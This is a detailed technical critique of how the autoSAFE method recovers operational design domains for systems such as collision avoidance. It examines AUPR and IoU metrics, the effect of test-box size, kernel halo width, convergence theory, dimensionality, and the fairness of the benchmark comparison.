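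minimum AUPR = 1 + (1 − π) ln(1 − π) / π.

For the cut square, the minimum AUPR is 0.10. In DLR's VerticalCAS test, 78.9% of the test points were inside the known region, so the worst possible ranking would score 0.58. An AUPR of 0.6 would be respectable on the two discs but very poor on VerticalCAS. Boyd and colleagues suggest subtracting the minimum and rescaling, so that the worst ranking gets 0 and the best gets 1 whatever the share of points inside the region. This doesn't change the order of methods on a single test, but it makes scores from different tests easier to compare. They warn that rescaling reduces the effect of the share but doesn't remove it.

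The dependence on π is unavoidable because a low enough threshold accepts everything. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) notes that the curve always ends at a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of positives. According to *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024), whether this is desirable depends on the context. In medical screening, the share of positives reflects a fact about the patients, but in a synthetic benchmark it comes from the size of the test box, which the developer chose.

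### What the size of the test box changes

The method that accepts the full square from −5 to 5, including the missing corner, can be tested in three boxes. The false-positive rate is the share of test points outside the true domain that the method accepts.

| Side of test box | Test points inside the region | False-positive rate | Precision and IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75.5% | 100% | 0.755 |
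| 20 | 18.9% | 7.6% | 0.755 |
| 40 | 4.7% | 1.6% | 0.755 |

The method makes the same mistake in every box. In the smallest box, every outside point is in the missing corner, and the method wrongly accepts all of them. The larger boxes add outside points that are far away and easy to reject, which lowers the false-positive rate. A developer could get the rate down to 1.6%, or any lower figure, by making the box bigger without improving the method.

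Precision and IoU stay the same because they never count the outside points that the method rejects. This may seem to contradict Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, who gives the formula

precision = recall / (recall + f / r),

where f is the false-positive rate and r is the ratio of inside to outside test points. Precision falls as r falls, provided that f stays the same. That would be so if the extra outside points were as difficult as the old ones. Here they are easier, so f shrinks in step with r and the two changes cancel.

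Fixing the ratio of positives to negatives, a common remedy for unequal shares, makes the problem worse here. Williams mentions evaluations that use one standard ratio for all tasks. If a developer drew equal numbers of points inside and outside the cut square, the same faulty method would have a precision of 0.50 in the smallest box, 0.93 in the middle one and 0.98 in the largest. DLR's calibration test also used equal numbers, 5,000 points of each kind, so its high rejection rates depend on how far out the outside points lay.

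The box must still be large enough to contain everything the method accepts. A method that ignored x₂ would accept an endless strip from x₁ = −5 to x₁ = 5. Its precision and IoU would both be 0.755 in the smallest box, 0.378 in the middle one and 0.189 in the largest. In the smallest box, it would look no worse than a method that had learned both ranges.

AUPR also changes with the size of the box, by an amount that depends on the method. It falls from 0.755 to 0.047 across the three boxes for random guessing, but stays the same as the box grows further if a method already ranks all distant points below those in the region. A large box therefore widens the gap between good and bad rankings without making the boundary harder to find.

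### Doubling the box in many dimensions

Doubling each side of a two-parameter box multiplies its area by 4. With five parameters, the volume grows by a factor of 2⁵ = 32. Christensen and colleagues report tests with up to twelve parameters, for which the factor is 2¹² = 4,096. The table shows how 100,000 uniform test points would be spread if the region completely filled its original box of side 10. Any further constraint on the region leaves fewer points inside it.

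| Parameters | Share inside, at most | Points inside, at most | Points outside, but within 0.5 in every parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 | 25,000 | 5,250 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 3,125 | about 1,910 |
| 12 | 1/4,096 | about 24 | about 52 |

With 24 inside points, misclassifying one changes recall by about 4 percentage points. If the true recall were 0.9, the estimate would have a standard deviation of about 6 points from chance alone. The last column also matters, because most false inclusions are likely to lie just outside the boundary. In twelve dimensions, only about 52 of the 100,000 points would lie in that strip, and nearly all the others would be so far away that almost any method could reject them.

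Developers can avoid the shortage by drawing inside and outside points separately. They can estimate recall from the inside points and the false-positive rate from the outside points, then put both into Williams's formula with the true volume ratio. The recall estimate would then be accurate for any number of parameters. Precision would still be difficult to estimate, because with r near 1/4,096, even a false-positive rate of 0.1% lowers it to about 0.2. To estimate rates that low, the developer would need very many outside points or a much tighter box.

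### A definition of similarity that does not measure recovery

The DLR paper also formally defines when two ODDs are similar. In its notation, an ODD contains both a region of conditions and an output function. For a collision avoidance system, the output function is the policy that assigns an advisory to every state. Two ODDs are similar if they produce the same outputs except on sets of inputs with zero volume, such as a line in a plane.

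Ignoring sets of zero volume is sensible, since it hardly matters whether the boundary belongs to the region. Comparing outputs is a problem, though. If the output function is constant, as for a system that always gives the same advice, any two regions with positive volume generate the same output and count as similar, even if they don't overlap. The cut square would then be similar to a tiny disc at the far end of the test box.

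Using realistic functions only partly solves the problem. HorizontalCAS, the counterpart of VerticalCAS that advises pilots to turn left or right, has five possible advisories. A small region in which all five occur would generate the same outputs as the full ODD. So although two ODDs with the same region and output function are always similar, similar ODDs can have very different regions.

The paper's convergence theorem uses a better quantity, the mismatched volume, which is the volume of conditions that belong to one region but not the other. IoU equals 1 minus the ratio of the mismatched volume to the volume of the two regions' union. The mismatched volume shrinks to zero as uniformly drawn anchors accumulate, so IoU approaches 1. The theorem doesn't give the number of anchors required for a given IoU, so the benchmark is still needed.

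### How one-class research makes its outside points

Researchers working on one-class classifiers also lack outside examples, and they usually have no formula for labeling them. *Generating Artificial Outliers in the Absence of Genuine Ones* (Steinbuss and Böhm, 2020) surveys methods for creating artificial ones. The most common is to scatter points uniformly in a box around the records, sometimes with the bounds extended by 10% or 20%. DLR's test box is built the same way, but with a much wider margin. DLR's labels are more reliable because they come from a formula. Without one, an artificial point that lands among the normal records is still labeled an outlier.

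Other generators place points closer to the data. One finds the records on the edge and moves them outwards by roughly the usual distance between neighbours. Another, marginal sampling, picks each parameter's value independently from the recorded values. This keeps every parameter within its range but breaks the relations between parameters, so it seems well suited to ODDs. On the cut square, about 12% of these points would land in the missing corner and the rest would be valid. Every outside point would therefore test the relation between x₁ and x₂, compared with 7.6% of the outside points in DLR's box.

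The choice of generator strongly affects scores. Steinbuss and Böhm trained support vector machines on 16 data sets, using 11 kinds of artificial outlier, and tested them on both artificial and genuine outliers. They measured the correlation between predicted and true labels, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. The median was 0.84 for test outliers from a uniform box, 0.18 for genuine outliers, 0.12 for outliers from marginal sampling, and 0.06 for records pushed outwards from the edge.

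They suspect that uniform outliers are easy to detect because most lie far from any normal record. Part of the gap probably also arises because most of the data sets were made for ordinary classification, with one class relabelled as outliers, and that class may overlap with the normal records too much for any method to separate them. Still, DLR's test points are of a kind that was among the easiest to detect, and they extend further out than those in the survey.

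Steinbuss and Böhm recommend testing with several types of outlier. This takes little extra work in a synthetic benchmark, because the formula gives the right label for any point, however it was generated. A developer could keep the uniform points for estimating IoU, add 10,000 more within half a unit of the boundary, and report the errors there separately.

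## How well do the methods recover known regions in two dimensions?

With 1,000 anchors, autoSAFE recovers simple two-dimensional regions well, but two older methods rank the test points better. In the October 2026 revision of their paper, Christensen and colleagues report AUPRs of 0.970 to 0.992 for autoSAFE on the cut square, ring, two discs and curved band. On every region, at least one other method scored higher, by up to 0.0155.

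The scores below come from the September 2026 revision, in which autoSAFE had slightly wider kernels. The last row is the AUPR expected from random guessing.

| Method | Cut square | Ring | Two discs | Curved band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.983 |
| Kernel density estimation | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.986 |
| AutoSAFE | 0.993 | 0.991 | 0.987 | 0.973 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.984 | 0.970 |
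| One-class support vector machine | 0.995 | 0.817 | 0.997 | 0.337 |
| Isolation forest | 0.952 | 0.918 | 0.972 | 0.821 |
| Convex hull | 0.988 | 0.901 | 0.482 | 0.332 |
| Random guessing | 0.189 | 0.118 | 0.035 | 0.042 |

The Gaussian mixture and kernel density estimation beat autoSAFE on all four regions. Nearest-neighbour distance, a much simpler method, comes within 0.003 of autoSAFE on each. Christensen and colleagues say that autoSAFE stays competitive in two dimensions, including on regions with holes and bends, and that it always computes the same region from the same records. They don't claim that it is the most accurate method.

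The gaps between the top four methods are too small to rank them from only one random seed. When the DLR team varied autoSAFE's two calibration constants, s and γ, its AUPR ranged from 0.978 to 0.998 on the cut square and from 0.973 to 0.998 on the ring. autoSAFE matched the Gaussian mixture's score at its best settings and fell below nearest-neighbour distance at its worst.

The convex hull does well on the cut square, which is convex, but badly on the two discs and the curved band. The support vector machine is among the best methods on the discs, but on the curved band it scores almost the same as the hull. Its kernel was probably too wide to follow the bend, so it included the area inside the curve.

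### Where the boundary falls

AUPR depends only on how the points are ranked, so a developer can't use it to tell where autoSAFE would draw the boundary. To test the boundary, the DLR researchers fixed the threshold at 0.5 and compared autoSAFE's IoU with the hull's. The IoU values below are from October.

| Region | AutoSAFE IoU | Convex hull IoU | Estimated average halo width | Average anchor spacing |
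|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 0.892 | 0.898 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Two discs | 0.855 | 0.488 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Curved band | 0.775 | 0.338 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

The paper doesn't give these halo widths, but they can be estimated from its scores. In September, the false-positive rates were high enough to explain almost all of the shortfall in IoU. AutoSAFE must therefore have accepted nearly every point inside the regions, with nearly all its errors outside. If that was still true in October, the IoU determines the width of the halo. On the ring, a strip of width h along both edges has an area of 10πh, and the ring itself has an area of 15π, so

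IoU = 15 / (15 + 10h).

An IoU of 0.892 gives h ≈ 0.18. The anchor spacing is the side length of the square each anchor would occupy if the anchors shared the region equally. The halo is roughly as wide as this spacing on all three regions. The curved band scores lowest mainly because it is thin, so a halo of a given width adds proportionally more to its area.

The hull scores slightly higher than autoSAFE on the ring even though it accepts the entire hole, because the hole has an area of only 3.1, while autoSAFE's halo covers about 5.7. But the halo is thin, and autoSAFE excludes about two-thirds of the hole, including its centre. In September, autoSAFE's wrongly accepted points were closer to the ring than the hull's, at an average distance of 0.167 against 0.358. The difference was much larger on the two discs (0.125 against 1.043) and the curved band (0.130 against 1.311).

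IoU is sensitive to kernel width. In September, the widest kernels were three median gaps wide. In October, they were reduced to 2.63 gaps for 1,000 anchors. Making the kernels an eighth narrower removed about a quarter of the false inclusions. AUPR fell slightly, but IoU rose from 0.864 to 0.892 on the ring, from 0.811 to 0.855 on the discs and from 0.723 to 0.775 on the curved band.

### Tilted bands

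The rotated band tests how well kernels that cannot tilt handle a close link between two parameters. With 1,000 anchors, autoSAFE's IoU fell from 0.916 for the level band to 0.808 at a slope of 1 and 0.744 at a slope of 3.

Part of this fall comes from the band getting thinner as it gets steeper. If all the error is a halo whose width is proportional to the anchor spacing, thinning alone would lower the score from 0.916 to about 0.89 at a slope of 1, so the tilt accounts for most of the first drop. At a slope of 3, thinning alone would lower the score from 0.808 to about 0.77, so the second drop is mostly due to thinning.

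The DLR team also compared upright and tilted kernels, using 100 anchors. Tilting made almost no difference for the level band, but it raised the IoU from 0.165 to 0.244 at a slope of 3, with a similar gain at a slope of 1. These scores may not be comparable with those for 1,000 anchors, because this test was a controlled comparison of kernel shapes, while the other used the tool's normal settings.

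### Calibrated thresholds and exclusion samples

A calibrated threshold would change the IoU values. With a false-exclusion budget of 10%, the region leaves out about a tenth of the valid conditions, so its IoU can't be much above 0.9 even with no halo. However, a stricter threshold also trims the halo.

The DLR researchers tested the calibration on the cut square, the ring and a five-parameter region. They drew pools of 500, 1,000 and 5,000 records, used half of each pool as anchors and half for calibration, and repeated every test 20 times. In the September revision, the false-exclusion rate was between 0.70% and 1.06% for a 1% budget, and between 4.86% and 5.21% for a 5% budget. For a 10% budget, the rate was similarly close to the budget.

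Rounding partly explains the lowest of these rates. With 250 calibration records, 1% of 251 rounds down to 2, so the algorithm uses the second-lowest affinity as its threshold and the expected rate is 2/251, or 0.8%. The ranges are narrow enough that the rates are probably averages over the 20 repetitions. With 250 records and a 10% budget, the rate from a single calibration has a standard deviation of about 1.9 percentage points, so a developer who calibrates once could easily end up with 8% or 12%.

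Exclusion samples can also trim the halo. On the cut square and the ring, the researchers added 10, 100 or 1,000 random exclusion samples and tried three affinity ceilings and four shrink factors, for a total of 72 combinations. In every case, the algorithm lowered the affinity of all the exclusion samples to the ceiling. With a threshold of 0.6, precision rose by up to 0.102 and recall fell by at most 0.018. The tool rejected at most 2.2% of the valid test points it had previously accepted.

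This took between 0 and 28,037 steps. Halving a kernel's variance takes 69 cuts with a shrink factor of 0.99 and one cut with a factor of 0.5. The exclusion samples came from all around the region, so the small loss of recall might not carry over to a log whose exclusion samples all lie in one place.

### What more anchors change

The researchers also varied the number of anchors on the cut square, using kernel widths they set by hand. The mean AUPR over five random seeds rose from 0.734 with 5 anchors to 0.903 with 25, 0.949 with 50 and 0.999 with 10,000. The standard deviation between seeds fell from 0.056 with 5 anchors to 0.012 with 50 and 0.0001 with 10,000. A different seed would therefore probably change the 1,000-anchor scores by only a few thousandths, at least on a region this simple.

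IoU also improves with more anchors when the tool calibrates its own widths. In the October revision, IoU on the ring and the cut square rose from 0.75–0.78 to 0.91 as anchor density increased. The halo is about as wide as the anchor spacing, so halving its width in two dimensions takes roughly four times as many anchors.

Another test measured how much the region depends on which anchors the tool receives. The researchers selected ten sets of anchors independently, built a region from each, and compared all 45 pairs of regions. With 100 anchors per set, the average IoU between two regions was between 0.77 and 0.79. With 3,000 per set, it was about 0.96, and every pair was above 0.95.

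Reproducibility is one of the main arguments for autoSAFE, but this result limits that argument for small data sets. The same 100 records always give the same region, but two operators who each recorded 100 conditions from the same operation would get regions that share only a little over three-quarters of their combined area.

### Why the halo grew with more data

The January 2026 version left users to choose the kernel constants and did not automatically narrow the kernels as anchors accumulated. For the revision, the researchers measured the effect on the cut square with a threshold of 0.5 and up to 30,000 anchors. With fixed widths, adding anchors moved the farthest accepted point from 1.027 to 3.426 outside the region. The region fits in a square with sides of 10, so a margin this wide on every side would make the accepted area about three times as large as the region.

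Adding anchors made the result worse because every anchor also adds a little support to conditions outside the region. Suppose that a condition lies a distance δ outside. Every anchor is at least δ away, so none can give the condition a local affinity above exp(−δ²/2κ), where κ is the largest variance. Together, N anchors can give it at most N times as much. The condition counts as inside only if its affinity reaches the threshold ζ, so the region can't extend further than

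ρ_N = √(2κ ln(N/ζ)).

With κ = 1 and ζ = 0.5, this limit is 3.3 for 100 anchors, 3.9 for 1,000 and 4.7 for 30,000. It grows very slowly, with the square root of the logarithm of N, but never levels off.

The limit is higher than the measured halo because it assumes that every anchor sits at the closest possible point. A more realistic estimate spreads the 30,000 anchors evenly over the region, which gives about 397 per unit of area. At a distance δ from a straight edge, their local affinities add up to about 397 × 2π × Q(δ), where Q(δ) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds δ. The combined affinity reaches 0.5 when this sum equals ln 2 (about 0.69), which happens at δ ≈ 3.45, close to the measured 3.426. An anchor on the edge contributes only 0.0026 at that distance, so the tool accepts the condition because hundreds of tiny contributions add up.

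Calibration fixes this by tying the kernel widths to the median gap d̃ between anchors. The limit becomes

s d̃ √(2 ln(N/ζ)).

In two dimensions, d̃ shrinks roughly as 1/√N, which easily outweighs the slow growth of the other terms. Increasing the number of anchors from 1,000 to 10,000 cuts the limit by a little under 60%. In the September revision, which allowed kernels up to three median gaps wide, the calibrated halo in the same test shrank to 0.101.

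AUPR did not reveal the problem. With fixed widths, conditions in the halo still had lower affinities than conditions inside the region, so the ranking stayed nearly perfect. The October revision reports AUPR values of 0.966 to 0.995 for fixed widths, but IoU values of only 0.189 to 0.294. Accepting every test point gives an IoU of 0.189 on the cut square. The AUPR of 0.999 with 10,000 anchors also came from hand-set widths, so it does not show that the boundary at a threshold of 0.5 was close to correct.

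An earlier version of the paper described the opposite error. It stated that the computed region approaches the true ODD from the inside and presented this cautious bias as a deliberate safety feature. The revised paper keeps that description only for sparsely sampled regions and warns that fixed kernels can extend too far where anchors are dense. This is a serious correction for a safety argument, because a developer relying on the earlier claim would have expected that a larger log could do no harm.

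### The convex hull as a stand-in for the truth

The January version also proposed judging a region, when the true one is unknown, by comparing it with the convex hull of the anchors. The authors called the hull a reliable stand-in because the curves measured against it had a high R² with those measured against the known region. But these curves were averages over all the anchor counts, and the known region was convex.

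The revision treats each anchor count separately. With 10,000 anchors, the match is almost perfect (R² is 0.99965 for precision and 1.000 for recall). With 50 anchors or fewer, the R² for precision is negative, which means that a flat line at the average of the true precision curve would match that curve better than the hull-based curve does.

The hull fails with few anchors because it is too small. By a standard formula for random points in a polygon, the hull misses about 20% of the cut square with 50 anchors and about 2% with 1,000. When autoSAFE correctly accepts a condition in the missing part, a comparison with the hull counts it as a false inclusion, which understates precision.

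Adding more anchors doesn't help if the region has a gap or an inward bend, because the hull of the anchors approaches the hull of the region rather than the region itself. If reconstructions were scored against the hull of the two discs, a perfect reconstruction of the discs would have an IoU of 0.50, while a method that also wrongly accepted everything between them would have an IoU of 1.

The proposal is also circular. The hull is a good stand-in when the region is convex and well sampled, but then the developer could use the hull itself as the ODD. On the cut square, the hull's AUPR was 0.988, compared with 0.993 for autoSAFE in September. The developer needs autoSAFE mainly for regions that are not convex, and there the developer can't use the hull to check the result. The revised paper calls the hull generally inadequate as a final description of an ODD.

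### How fair is the comparison?

autoSAFE's developers also chose the test regions and tuned the rival methods. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (2012) warns that such comparisons are often over-optimistic about the new method. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021) recommends treating them as informal, and reserves the term "neutral" for studies that focus on the comparison itself, ideally by authors equally experienced with every method. *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods* (2022) describes how researchers may unknowingly bias a comparison by adapting a method and its test to each other.

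The AUPR comparison avoids the most obvious form of this bias, because two other methods beat autoSAFE on every two-dimensional region. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies* mentions that authors may leave out the best competitors, but the DLR team included both of these. The change of kernel width in October lowered autoSAFE's AUPR, so it doesn't look like tuning for this comparison either.

The tuning of the competing methods is a weaker point. DLR's rule for the kernel density estimator favours narrow kernels. *Kernel Estimator and Bandwidth Selection for Density and its Derivatives* (2020) notes that such a rule would always select a width of zero if that were allowed, and *Kernel Density Estimation-Based Markov Models with Hidden State* (2018) explains that the estimate would then shrink to a spike on each record. The narrowest width on DLR's list was 0.05, which the rule almost certainly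 selected. Kernel density estimation still beat autoSAFE, so better tuning would probably have widened the gap.

The choice of settings may have hurt the support vector machine more. *Model Selection for Anomaly Detection* (Burnaev, Erofeev and Smolyakov, 2017) notes that the performance of one-class methods depends crucially on the kernel, and that ordinary cross-validation can't choose the kernel directly without examples from outside the region. The DLR team tried nine combinations of settings and kept the one that placed the training records furthest inside the boundary on average. This rule doesn't penalize a region for being too large, so it may explain the low scores on the ring and the curved band. Those scores are therefore weak evidence against support vector machines in general.

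The test data also suit autoSAFE, which bases all its kernel widths on the median gap between anchors. The anchors are spread evenly over each region, so this one gap describes the spacing everywhere. A region with dense records in one part and sparse records in another would be a harder test.

More importantly, the paper compares autoSAFE's IoU only with that of the convex hull, the weakest method on the two discs and the curved band. It gives no IoU for kernel density estimation, the Gaussian mixture or nearest-neighbour distance on these regions, so a developer can't tell whether autoSAFE's halo is narrower or wider than the ones those methods produce, even though false inclusions matter most for safety.

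A fairer test would give every method the same calibration records and the same false-exclusion budget, then count the false inclusions and measure how far outside the true region they lie. Someone other than the DLR team should choose the regions. *Living Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a shared collection of tests and stored results, so that developers can evaluate new methods on existing tests. *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation* takes a simpler approach, testing each of two competing methods on the design that the other's authors used. The DLR team has published its region formulas and released autoSAFE as open-source software, so another group could run either kind of test on its own.

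## Why is recovery harder with more parameters?

Each extra parameter leaves larger gaps between the anchors, and autoSAFE widens its kernels to bridge them. With two parameters and 1,000 anchors, the halo was between 0.1 and 0.2 units wide. With five parameters and the same number of anchors, the tool accepted 86% of the test points outside the region. Christensen and colleagues prove that the error eventually disappears for two or more parameters, but with five or more this may take far more records than any operator has.

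### The convergence theorem

The theorem, from the revised paper, concerns a known region R* with n parameters. The region must have positive volume and be compact, meaning that it is bounded and includes its own edge. Its boundary must be regular in a sense that allows corners but not infinitely sharp spikes. The anchors are independent draws, spread uniformly over R*, and the largest kernel width is √(ln N) median gaps. If R_N is the region computed from N anchors at any fixed threshold between 0 and 1, then with probability 1

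volume(R_N △ R*) → 0 as N → ∞,

where volume(R_N △ R*) is the mismatched volume of the two regions.

The proof treats conditions inside and outside R* separately. For a condition inside, the distance to the nearest anchor shrinks almost as fast as the median gap as the number of anchors N grows. The kernels shrink slightly more slowly because of the factor √(ln N), so the nearest anchor's kernel eventually becomes much wider than that distance. That anchor alone then gives the condition an affinity close to 1. The effect grows slowly, since going from a thousand anchors to a million only doubles ln N.

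The affinity of a condition at distance δ outside the domain is at most N exp(−δ²/2κ), the same bound that limits the halo. The largest variance κ shrinks roughly as N^(−2/n), so the exponential falls much faster than N grows and the affinity tends to zero. If the kernel widths are fixed, κ stays constant and this half of the proof fails, which is consistent with the growing halo in the two-parameter tests.

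The theorem doesn't require the parameters to be independent, so it also covers a tilted band. It doesn't cover merging duplicates, adjusting for exclusion samples or the conformal threshold. With a false-exclusion budget of 10%, the calibrated region leaves out about a tenth of R* however many anchors there are, so the mismatch can't shrink to zero.

The January version made a bolder claim, that a data-derived ODD can equal the hidden ODD behind the data. It counted two ODDs as equal if they generate the same data, which is a weak requirement, as the paper's own example shows. One ODD has two parameters between 0 and 1 and outputs their difference. The other has a single parameter between −1 and 1 and outputs it unchanged. Both produce every number from −1 to 1, so they count as equal even though the first region is a square and the second is a line. The theorem compares the regions themselves,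 but it only describes what happens in the limit.

### How fast the gaps close

The theorem gives no rate for the mismatched volume, but Christensen and colleagues also prove that the median gap between anchors shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/n), so halving it takes 2ⁿ times as many anchors. The last column below is an estimate for a box with sides of 10 and ignores edge effects.

| Parameters | Anchors needed to halve the gap | Effect of ten times as many anchors | Median gap with 1,000 anchors |
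|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times as many | 68% smaller | 0.15 |
| 5 | 32 times as many | 37% smaller | 1.7 |
| 12 | 4,096 times as many | 17% smaller | 5.3 |

With twelve parameters, the distance from an anchor to its nearest neighbour is typically more than half the width of the box. Reducing this distance to 0.15 would require about 180 million anchors with five parameters and about 5 × 10²¹ with twelve. The VerticalCAS data set, which is large for this field, has 622,110 anchors.

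The limit on the halo shrinks more slowly than the gaps because it also contains logarithms of N, which grow. At a threshold of 0.5, going from 100 to 10,000 anchors lowers the limit by 81% with two parameters but by only 23% with five. With twelve parameters, the limit rises by about 30% and starts to fall only above 100,000 anchors. The actual halo may be narrower than the limit, but the theorem doesn't guarantee a narrow halo for a developer with twelve parameters and a few thousand records.

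### A good ranking with a useless boundary

The five-parameter region is the hardest in the DLR comparison. In the revised paper, autoSAFE with 1,000 anchors had an AUPR of 0.856 on this region, compared with 0.882 for the Gaussian mixture, 0.868 for the support vector machine and 0.854 for nearest-neighbour distance. With the same settings, autoSAFE scored 0.850 in another experiment in the paper, so its lead over nearest-neighbour distance could easily be chance. Random guessing would score about 0.02, so all four methods ranked the test points well.

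Kernel density estimation, which had beaten autoSAFE on every two-parameter region, scored only 0.692, probably again because the tuning rule favours narrow kernels. If the rule chose a width of 0.05 while neighbouring anchors were more than 1.5 apart, the estimate depended almost entirely on the nearest anchor.

At a threshold of 0.5, autoSAFE's boundary was little better than accepting every test point. Its IoU stayed between 0.022 and 0.029 for anchor counts from 100 to 10,000. Accepting every point would have given an IoU of about 0.021, because the true region fills roughly 2.1% of the test box. The false-positive rate was 0.864, and only about 1 in 40 of the conditions that autoSAFE accepted were inside the region.

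Wider kernels explain most of this. The median gap in this region is about 1.6, so the widest kernels are about 4.2 wide, in a region only 10 across. An anchor on the region's edge can give an affinity of 0.49 to a condition 5 units outside the region, which is as far as the test box extends on that side. Two such anchors are enough to put the condition over the threshold. With two parameters, the widest kernels are only about 0.4 wide, so the same anchor would contribute almost nothing.

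The ranking stays correct because conditions inside the region still have more anchors around them. Suppose that 200 anchors each give a local affinity of 0.5 to a condition inside, and 40 anchors each give 0.5 to a condition outside. The combined affinity falls short of 1 by 0.5²⁰⁰ (about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹) for the condition inside and by 0.5⁴⁰ (about 9 × 10⁻¹³) for the one outside. This correct order raises AUPR, but a threshold of 0.5 accepts both conditions, and separating them requires a threshold above 0.999999999999.

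The convex hull had the lowest AUPR, 0.632, but it probably drew a far better boundary. This region is convex, so the hull of the anchors can't extend outside it. An AUPR of 0.632 therefore implies that the hull covered about 62% of the region with no false inclusions, which gives an IoU of about 0.62. A developer who chose a method for this region by AUPR would have ranked the hull last. The hull would have been less suitable for a region with a hole.

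### Narrower kernels

Away from the edges, the expected number of anchors within s median gaps of a condition is about (ln 2) sⁿ, where n is the number of parameters. For 1,000 anchors, the calibration rule gives s = 2.63, so the expected number is about 5 with two parameters and 87 with five. The weak contributions that formed the halo in two dimensions therefore add up much faster in five. With twelve parameters, the formula gives 76,000, so a kernel would cover the whole region many times over.

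Christensen and colleagues report that reducing s raised the IoU on the five-parameter region considerably, to 0.591 at s = 1 and 0.645 at s = 0.75. AUPR barely changed, and it stayed between 0.825 and 0.909 over the whole grid of settings they tried with 1,000 anchors.

The researchers could tell that 0.75 was a good value only because they had the region's formula. A developer who relied on held-out valid records couldn't detect false inclusions, so at a fixed threshold they would always prefer wider kernels.

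A rule that sets the width from the number of parameters would avoid the problem, and the DLR team tried two. Dividing s by √n raised the five-parameter IoU to between 0.217 and 0.289. It also slightly raised the IoU of two regions with two parameters and 1,000 anchors, from 0.894 and 0.870 to 0.901 and 0.917. But with only 100 anchors, the ring's IoU fell from 0.772 to 0.679. Dividing by n made the two-parameter kernels too narrow even with 1,000 anchors, and the IoU values dropped to 0.709 and 0.772. The team leaves a justified rule to future work. Any such rule would still satisfy the convergence theorem, because n stays fixed while N grows, so the theorem can't be used to choose between them.

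### What calibration repairs

Conformal calibration fixes the most obvious fault, the wrong threshold of 0.5. It can set the threshold extremely close to 1 if the affinities of the valid records lie there. In the DLR calibration tests, which included the five-parameter region, the tool rejected 93.6% to 99.8% of the outside points. At a threshold of 0.5, it had rejected only 13.6% of the outside points for that region.

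These rejection rates look better than they are, because the five-parameter region is so small relative to its doubled test box that even a small percentage of outside points, if wrongly accepted, can outnumber all the points inside. If the outside points came from the whole box and recall was 0.9, rejecting 99.8% of them would give a precision of about 0.9, but rejecting 93.6% would give only about 0.2. The paper doesn't report which rate belongs to which region.

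Calibration also doesn't change how conditions rank by affinity. If a condition outside the region has a higher affinity than many valid ones, no threshold can exclude it without excluding them too. The guarantee doesn't limit the size of the region either, and *On Volume Minimization in Conformal Regression* (2025) notes that most researchers check that size only by experiment. El-Yaniv and Nisenson describe the same problem in one-class support vector machines, which control the share of valid records rejected but may not find the smallest region that contains the rest.

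A developer could choose kernel widths without a known region by comparing the sizes of the regions they produce. For each candidate width, the developer would calibrate the threshold, scatter unlabelled points over the test box and count how many fall inside the region. The width with the lowest count gives the smallest region for the same budget. The final calibration would need a separate set of records, because choosing the width and setting the threshold on the same records weakens the guarantee. The smallest region may also leave out valid conditions that are rare in the log.

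Even with this approach, nobody can guarantee the smallest possible region for arbitrary data without restricting the problem, according to *Computing High-dimensional Confidence Sets for Arbitrary Distributions* (2025). The paper's own method is judged only against the best region in a limited class of shapes. In return, the number of records it needs grows with the square of the number of parameters, so going from two parameters to twelve takes 36 times as much data. That is a far smaller increase than closing the gaps between anchors would require. A developer who assumes a simple shape needs much less data but may miss a hole or an inward bend in the region.

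### What other methods could achieve

Statisticians call this problem support estimation and have worked out convergence rates for several methods and types of region. *Rate of convergence for geometric inference based on the empirical Christoffel function* (Vu, Bachoc and Pauwels, 2019) compares many of them. The table converts three of these rates into the amount of data needed to halve the error, ignoring logarithmic factors.

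| Case | Error shrinks as | 2 parameters | 5 parameters | 12 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal balls around the records | N^(−1/n) | 4 times | 32 times | 4,096 times |
| Boundary without corners, suitable method | N^(−2/(n+1)) | 2.8 times | 8 times | 91 times |
| Records thin out steadily to zero at the edge, best possible | N^(−1/(n+1)) | 8 times | 64 times | 8,192 times |

The first row measures how far the worst error lies from the true region, and the third measures mismatched volume. The second rate holds for both. Vu and colleagues also analyse a method that encloses the data with a polynomial. When records are plentiful right up to the edge, its error shrinks at a rate close to N^(−1/(n+2)), so halving the error with five parameters takes about 128 times the data. Its main advantage is that it describes the region with a simple formula.

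The faster rate in the second row requires a boundary smooth enough for a ball of fixed size to roll along it, both inside and outside. Most ODDs don't qualify, because a table of parameter ranges describes a box, which has corners. Aamari, Aaron and Levrard (2021), in *Minimax Boundary Estimation and Estimation with Boundary*, explain that such corners keep the worst-case rate at about N^(−1/n) even if the region is convex. They call the outlook for data with many parameters "hopeless" unless the data have some simpler structure. The slower rate at corners matters for safety because a corner is where several parameters reach their limits together.

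Real data sometimes vary in fewer independent ways than there are recorded parameters. Air pressure and altitude, for example, vary together so closely that recording both adds little. Aamari and colleagues show that if the records lie on a smooth surface with d dimensions, how fast the error shrinks as data are added depends on d, not on the number of recorded parameters. If twelve parameters vary in only three independent ways, halving the error would take about 4 times the data, provided the surface has a smooth edge. The DLR theorem doesn't cover this case, because such a surface has no volume in the full parameter space.

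Theory also supports narrower kernels. *Adaptation to lowest density regions with application to support recovery* (Patschkowski and Rohde, 2014) shows that the best kernel width for estimating a density overall is too wide near the edge of the data. Its method narrows the kernels where records are scarce and comes close to the best possible convergence rate. The analysis doesn't give a value for s, however, because it covers averaged kernels and autoSAFE adds up support without averaging.

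Aubin-Frankowski and Petit proved a result for support vector machines that resembles the DLR theorem. With enough data and narrow enough kernels, their method can recover any compact region. In their proof, the region stays within σ√(2 ln N) of the records, where σ is the kernel width. This distance is almost the same as autoSAFE's limit. They give no rate either.

### The runs with up to twelve parameters

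Christensen and colleagues mention synthetic tests with two to twelve parameters, but they don't report separate scores for the largest regions. The January version reports R² values above 0.973 for tests with up to ten parameters. As with two parameters, those values compare the hull with the known region and don't measure recovery. If these tests also used 100,000 points in a doubled box, fewer than 100 would have been inside a ten-parameter region.

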